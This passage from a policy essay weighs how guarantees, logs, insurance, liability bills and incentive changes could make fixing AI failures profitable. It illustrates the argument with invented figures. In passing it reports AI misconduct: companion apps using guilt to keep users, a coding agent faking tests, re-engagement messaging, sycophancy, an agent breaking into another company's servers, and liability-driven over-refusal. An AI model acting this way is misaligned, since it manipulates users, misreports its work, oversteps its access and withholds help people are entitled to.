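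It also matters which result the buyer pays for, and one of Sierra's examples is keeping a subscriber. A seller that earns $10 for each customer who tries to cancel and then stays could profit from the same appeals to guilt and curiosity that AI companions use when people say goodbye. A buyer could reduce this risk by paying only for customers who are still subscribed six months later. Outsiders usually can't check which definition a buyer chose because Sierra agrees on it with each customer in a private offer, according to AWS.

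### Guarantees and their exclusions

Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers a customer $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of its conversations. Only businesses in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month can apply. At the list price, resolving 65% of 250,000 conversations would bring Intercom about $161,000 a month, so the payment would exceed six months of fees. This gives Intercom a strong reason to resolve more conversations. But Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 76%, and a wrong answer that nobody questions appears to count as a resolution.

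Intercom's other guarantee is a refund for dissatisfied new customers. The *Fin Guarantee* (2025) requires them to ask within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations, and covers only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million. A business that stopped after 250 conversations at $0.99 each would get back $247.50, less than one misled passenger like Moffatt would cost it.

Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* sets a target of 99.8% uptime, but the company's bot, Fin, counts as up whenever it can generate text, so it could meet the target even if it answered every question wrongly.

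None of these promises covers the harm a wrong answer does. A guarantee that covered it could change the seller's decision. Suppose an AI travel agent makes a million bookings a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at an average cost of $300. A $100,000 fix that halves the errors saves the seller only $15,000 if its returned share is 0.1, but $150,000 if it repays every loss. Before the fix, the guarantee would cost the seller about 30 cents per booking, which it would probably add to the price.

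Such a guarantee might also win customers. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed scheme of financial guarantees against agents' mistakes. Its designers argue that people will trust agents only with low-risk tasks unless something limits their possible losses. If they are right, ΔR could be positive.

The likely side effect is defensive design, in which a company changes the product mainly to protect itself. The travel seller might refuse to book non-refundable tickets, or ask the customer to approve every booking and then exclude approved bookings from the guarantee. Approval would protect the seller much more than the customer, judging by how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

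### Logs and incident reports

A guarantee helps only people who notice a loss and can show what caused it. Intercom lets a business look up every conversation it paid for. An airline could check 500 of these conversations a month against its refund policy and find wrong answers that no passenger had reported.

A useful log for a coding agent would list each file the agent changed, each command it ran and each test it edited. In the earlier example of faked tests, only half the customers who noticed a problem blamed the agent. If a log let all of them trace the problem to the agent, the seller's returned share would double from 0.05 to 0.10. The seller would still lose $200,000 on a $300,000 fix that prevented $1 million of harm, because four in five customers would never notice the problem.

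Logs can also compromise people's privacy, especially when they record conversations with an AI companion. The user could keep the only copy of a log, but then the company could not search it for failures. An agent's log is easier to limit, because it can record that the agent deleted a file without recording anything about the user's feelings.

Reporting rules can reveal failures that no individual victim has a reason to pursue. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want to require leading developers to report incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bill from Sen. Mark Warner would instead create a voluntary reporting system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A company that reports voluntarily can look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. Mandatory reporting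 reduces this disadvantage, though a company that never looks for incidents will still have none to report.

Another approach is to protect developers from lawsuits if they disclose their models' failures. VentureBeat describes a Senate proposal, the RISE Act, that would require developers to publish known failures and update their documents within 30 days of finding a new one. Doctors and lawyers who use the models would remain liable to their patients and clients. This might give developers a reason to look for failures, but it would also lower their returned share for disclosed failures. The trade makes most sense where the professional can use the disclosure to prevent the harm.

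### How insurance can price a failure

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer expects a business to cause $200,000 of claims a year and charges it a $300,000 premium. If a $100,000 fix halves the expected claims and the premium falls in proportion, the business saves $150,000 a year in premiums. Insurance is especially useful for rare failures, which may never appear in a company's accounts.

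The insurance premium has to depend on how safe the product is. If a careful company and a careless one both pay $300,000, the careless one can't lower its premium by improving, and it may have less reason to improve than it would without insurance.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company has no reason to insure against harm it doesn't expect to pay for. It adds that a law requiring insurance would not solve this, because premiums would no longer match the real risk. The premium for a free chatbot with a returned share of 0.01 would reflect only about 1% of the harm.

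Some insurers exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. They have little past data for setting prices, and one faulty model can harm many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims, or $10 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a bad update causes every loss, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is still $10 million, but an insurer with $100 million could cover the independent losses and not the $1 billion.

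Even insurance policies that don't mention AI can leave gaps in coverage. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reports a warning that many of them don't cover incidents such as fraudulent transfers, which AI could make more common. It also describes two specialist products from Armilla, a start-up that has worked with Lloyd's of London. One backs an AI vendor's promise about how well its product will perform, and the other covers liability from using AI.

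Some specialist insurance comes with safety conditions. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance whose price depends on how safe the AI system is. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares the audits to independent crash tests for cars.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained insurance after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company cites giving a customer wrong information as an example of an insurable risk. Its announcement omits the policy's limit, premium and exclusions, so a buyer can't tell from it how much the insurer would pay if an agent misled 1,000 passengers.

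There are also too few tests to catch rare failures reliably. If spread evenly, they come to about 417 per category, which gives only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a failure that appears in one test in 1,000. A certificate is better evidence if the tests are harder than ordinary use, as AIUC's are meant to be, and if the insurer keeps checking the agent after certifying it.

### Taking the profit out of a failure

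A company can change which metrics it asks its employees to increase. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A team with that goal has a reason to keep the messages even if they bother some users.

A target for time spent can block a fix that would make money for the company as a whole. Suppose removing the messages would save $2 million in refunds and lawsuits, but the savings would appear in another department's budget, and weekly use would fall enough to cost the product team its $200,000 bonus. The company could correct this by charging the team for refunds and legal claims, or by dropping time spent from its targets.

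If the team's bonus depended on whether users called a conversation helpful, the team would have a reason to make the chatbot more sycophantic. Answers collected a month later would be harder to manipulate, but they would cost more to collect, and many users would not reply.

A ban on manipulative farewells would be easier to check. An auditor could say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies that use guilt or pressure, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Flourish sent none, so an app can follow the rule. But a company could get around it by waiting until the next morning to send a message that plays on the user's curiosity, so the rule should also cover uninvited messages.

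A ban that applies to every companion app may also cost each company less than stopping alone would. A company that stops alone may lose some users to a competitor whose app still tries to keep them from leaving, and a ban would reduce that competitor's advantage.

Companies can also limit features for minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation links harm to young users with chatbots' memory and human-like personas. Turning off memory for teenagers might weaken their attachment to the chatbot and reduce subscriptions, but it could also stop the chatbot from connecting a suicidal message with a question in a later chat. Companies could instead ban only romantic personas and keep memory for safety. Teenagers may still move to an app with fewer protections, so Americans for Responsible Innovation wants rules that cover every chatbot company.

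### Cheaper tests and repairs

Companies can split the cost of a test by sharing it. If a good test for emotional dependence costs $1 million to build, 20 developers could pay $50,000 each. Gray Swan's tracker already gives buyers a common measure of cheating, and ElevenLabs says its platform takes customers up to 75% of the way to AIUC certification. Developers may train their models to pass the shared test, so its owner has to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

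Governments can subsidise this work, as Britain does by funding its AI Security Institute to test models. The public may then pay for tests that a rich developer would have run anyway. The effect also depends on who receives the subsidy. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy to deployers made products safer, while a subsidy to the developer mostly replaced work the deployers would have done.

### Bills that would change the calculation

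By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of its major proposals for regulating advanced AI. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, had reached the House floor.

The most ambitious proposal on liability is the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have invoked such a rule after OpenAI's agent broke into its servers.

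The rule might have done nothing for the women whose photographs Grok edited, since Grok did what its users asked. It would also do little for a victim who never finds out which model caused the harm. The draft would let the government test models inside AI companies, which might reveal some of those failures. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Maloy is the only Republican who backs it.

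Other proposals would help different victims:

- Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, as Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) explains. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay.
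- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would cancel business contracts that pass a leading developer's liability to someone else. A second bill from the Future of Life Institute would also ban forced arbitration and let people sue up to six years after discovering an injury.

The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules.

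Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law imposing a duty of care on chatbot companies, which would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to catch the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is plausible for the missing crisis hotlines, which testers could find in an afternoon, but less likely for dependence that takes a year to develop.

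Legislators also disagree about how far the duty should reach. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft would apply it to developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another Senate draft, which combines a duty of care with a rule that would override state AI laws. If the federal duty were weaker than the state laws it replaced, the returned share could fall.

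### What these measures could make worse

Higher prices are a fair objection to guarantees and liability, but part of the increase only replaces losses customers already bear. In the travel example, each customer would pay 30 cents more and no longer risk losing $300. Lawyers, audits and false claims add further costs, which could exceed the harm prevented if a rule is poorly designed.

Small companies have more reason to object to certification because they spread its cost over fewer users. If certification costs $100,000, a company with a million users pays 10 cents per user and one with 10,000 users pays $10. Some small companies would leave the market or build on a large company's certified platform. Exempting small companies would help competition, but it could also shift risky products to companies too small to pay for the damage.

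Liability can also lead a company to make its chatbot refuse too much. A company can lose a lawsuit over a bad answer about suicide, but few people will sue because a chatbot refused to discuss their sadness. Legislators could reduce this imbalance by requiring tests for both harmful answers and needless refusals.

### The companion example again

In the invented example, a fix would cost the developer of a companion app $500,000 plus $300,000 in lost revenue, and would prevent $1 million of harm. It therefore pays only if the returned share exceeds 0.8. Suppose 25% of harmed users notice the harm, 40% of those trace it to the app, and this last group recovers half of its losses on average. The returned share is then 0.05.

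The table adds one measure at a time. Its effects are invented too.

| Measure added | Returned share | Lost revenue | Cost of fix | Share needed | Gain from fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | $300,000 | $500,000 | 0.8 | −$750,000 |
| Users keep logs, so 80% trace the harm | 0.10 | $300,000 | $500,000 | 0.8 | −$700,000 |
| Public incident reports, so 50% notice it | 0.20 | $300,000 | $500,000 | 0.8 | −$600,000 |
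| A duty of care, so victims recover their full losses | 0.40 | $300,000 | $500,000 | 0.8 | −$400,000 |
| A flat subscription, so the fix loses less revenue | 0.40 | $100,000 | $500,000 | 0.6 | −$200,000 |
| Shared tests and repair methods | 0.40 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.3 | +$100,000 |

The fix pays only with all five measures. If any one were removed, the developer would lose at least $100,000 by making the fix. The returned share stays below 0.8, but that is enough because the other measures lower the required share from 0.8 to 0.3.

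Larger damages could replace some of these measures. Without any of them, only one harmed user in ten notices the harm and traces it to the app, so the company would have to owe each user who does eight times their loss before a fix became profitable. With logs and incident reports, four in ten would trace the harm to the app, and damages of twice their loss would be enough.

The measures cost money too. If logs, reports and lawsuits cost more than $800,000 a year, they would cancel society's gain from a $200,000 fix that prevented $1 million of harm. They might still be worthwhile if they also made other fixes profitable.

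A regulator that can measure the failure directly could use a fine instead. Without any of the five measures, the developer needs another $750,000 to break even, so a $3 million fine would be enough if the developer had a one-in-four chance of being caught. A fine would suit clingy farewells, which an auditor can count, much better than bad advice that a user mistakes for good.
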